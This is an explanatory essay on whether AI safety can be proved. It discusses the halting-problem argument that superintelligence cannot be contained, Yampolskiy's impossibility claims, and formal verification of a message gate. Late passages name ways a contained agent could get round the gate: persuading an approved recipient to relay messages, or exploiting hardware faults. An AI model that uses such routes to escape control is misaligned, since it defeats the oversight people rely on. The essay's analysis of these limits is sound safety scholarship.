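Testing can never cover every situation, so it is natural to ask whether somebody could prove that a system is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no general method for doing so can exist. An academic journal published the paper in 2021. The argument is a proof by contradiction, and it relies on a famous result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in 1936:

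1. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.
2. Suppose that somebody had a harm checker, a procedure that always gave the right answer, in a finite time, about whether a given program would harm people.
3. Take any program T, with any input. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
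4. The new program harms people if T stops, and doesn't if T runs for ever.
5. By applying the harm checker to the new program, one could therefore find out whether T stops. This would work for every T.
6. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including harmful ones. They conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy that blocks the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

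Some researchers argue that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. Rice's theorem generalises Turing's result on the halting problem. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. If being uncontrollable is such a property, no procedure can sort all possible programs into those below the control boundary and those above it.

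The proof is sound, but its result is narrower than the paper's title. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, whereas a developer needs to be right about only one and can choose which one to build. The assumption that a superintelligence could run any program doesn't change this much, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory could too, and people contain laptops without difficulty.

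The checker in the proof must also never approve a harmful program or reject a harmless one. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from building it. A time limit also avoids the problem, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many.

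The proof also doesn't deal with probabilities, so it is compatible with a checker that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time about the programs people actually write. Alfonseca and colleagues partly accept this. They point out that nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, but people use their phones confidently anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, particularly one that keeps learning, and describe their result as a limit on guaranteeing zero risk.

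They also use a puzzle to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, among all programs of the same size for a very simple kind of computer. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could prove that it was the busy beaver, because nobody knew whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that it was, and a computer checked the proof. No general method exists for finding busy beavers, but the collaboration solved this case by studying each of the difficult programs. The difficulty grows extremely fast with program size, though, and a modern AI model is vastly larger than a five-state program.

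Yampolskiy defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and argues that it has no solution. He distinguishes proving that something is impossible from not seeing how to do it, and aims for proof. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest version of the problem would also solve the easier ones.

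That reasoning doesn't work in reverse. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control many less capable systems, and Yampolskiy leaves those cases for later work. The boundary must lie somewhere among them, between a program that plays noughts and crosses and his worst case, so his argument is better evidence that the boundary exists than of where it is.

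Yampolskiy also says that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept literally, because cutting the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would be an enormous improvement. But he has a point about the long run, because even a small yearly risk adds up unless people keep reducing it.

### Systems built so that people can check them

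Supporters of provable guarantees accept that nobody can check every program, so they propose building AI that people can check. They want developers to provide a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a precise definition of the outcomes it must avoid, and a proof that it avoids them or that the probability of harm is below some limit. A simple program can verify the proof even if a very complicated AI found it, because checking the steps of a proof is much easier than finding them.

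Checking a program's behaviour on every possible input works well for small programs. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two symbols, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, positions, and a computer can check what the program does in every one. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, too many to check individually. A proof about the model's behaviour would have to rely on some regular structure in the model, but training doesn't produce weights that people can easily analyse.

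One way around this is to prove something about the system's surroundings. Suppose an agent can send messages only through a gate, a short program that compares each address with a list of 20 approved ones. Engineers could prove that the gate never forwards a message to an address that isn't on the list. The proof would hold however intelligent the agent was, and nobody would need to understand its weights. Unlike an inability argument, it would remain valid when the company replaced the agent with a better one.

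The guarantee covers only what the engineers put into their model. The agent might persuade one of the 20 recipients to pass a message on, or exploit a fault in hardware that the engineers assumed was perfect. Engineers could add more conditions, but "no message leads to serious harm" is far harder to state mathematically than "no message goes to an address that isn't on the list". Yampolskiy adds that researchers generally regard restrictions on what a superintelligence can do as temporary measures at best. A temporary restriction could still be useful if it lasted long enough for researchers to study the system safely.

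Formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs, already has practical uses, and Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example. They argue that it can't be extended to superintelligence, because an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in information about the whole world and be free to run any kind of program. This is a serious objection to proving that such an AI is harmless in everything it does, but a weaker objection to the gate, since an AI could study an epidemic on a sealed computer and send its findings to 20 epidemiologists.

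The safety case for Bengio's predictor is a more ambitious attempt to reason mathematically about the AI itself, but engineers have not yet shown that they can meet its assumptions. Nobody appears to have proved a useful limit on the harm that a general-purpose agent could do on the open internet. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of how people and other computers respond to the agent's actions, and at present even OpenAI's forecasts of how often its own chatbot will misbehave can be wrong by a factor of 21.
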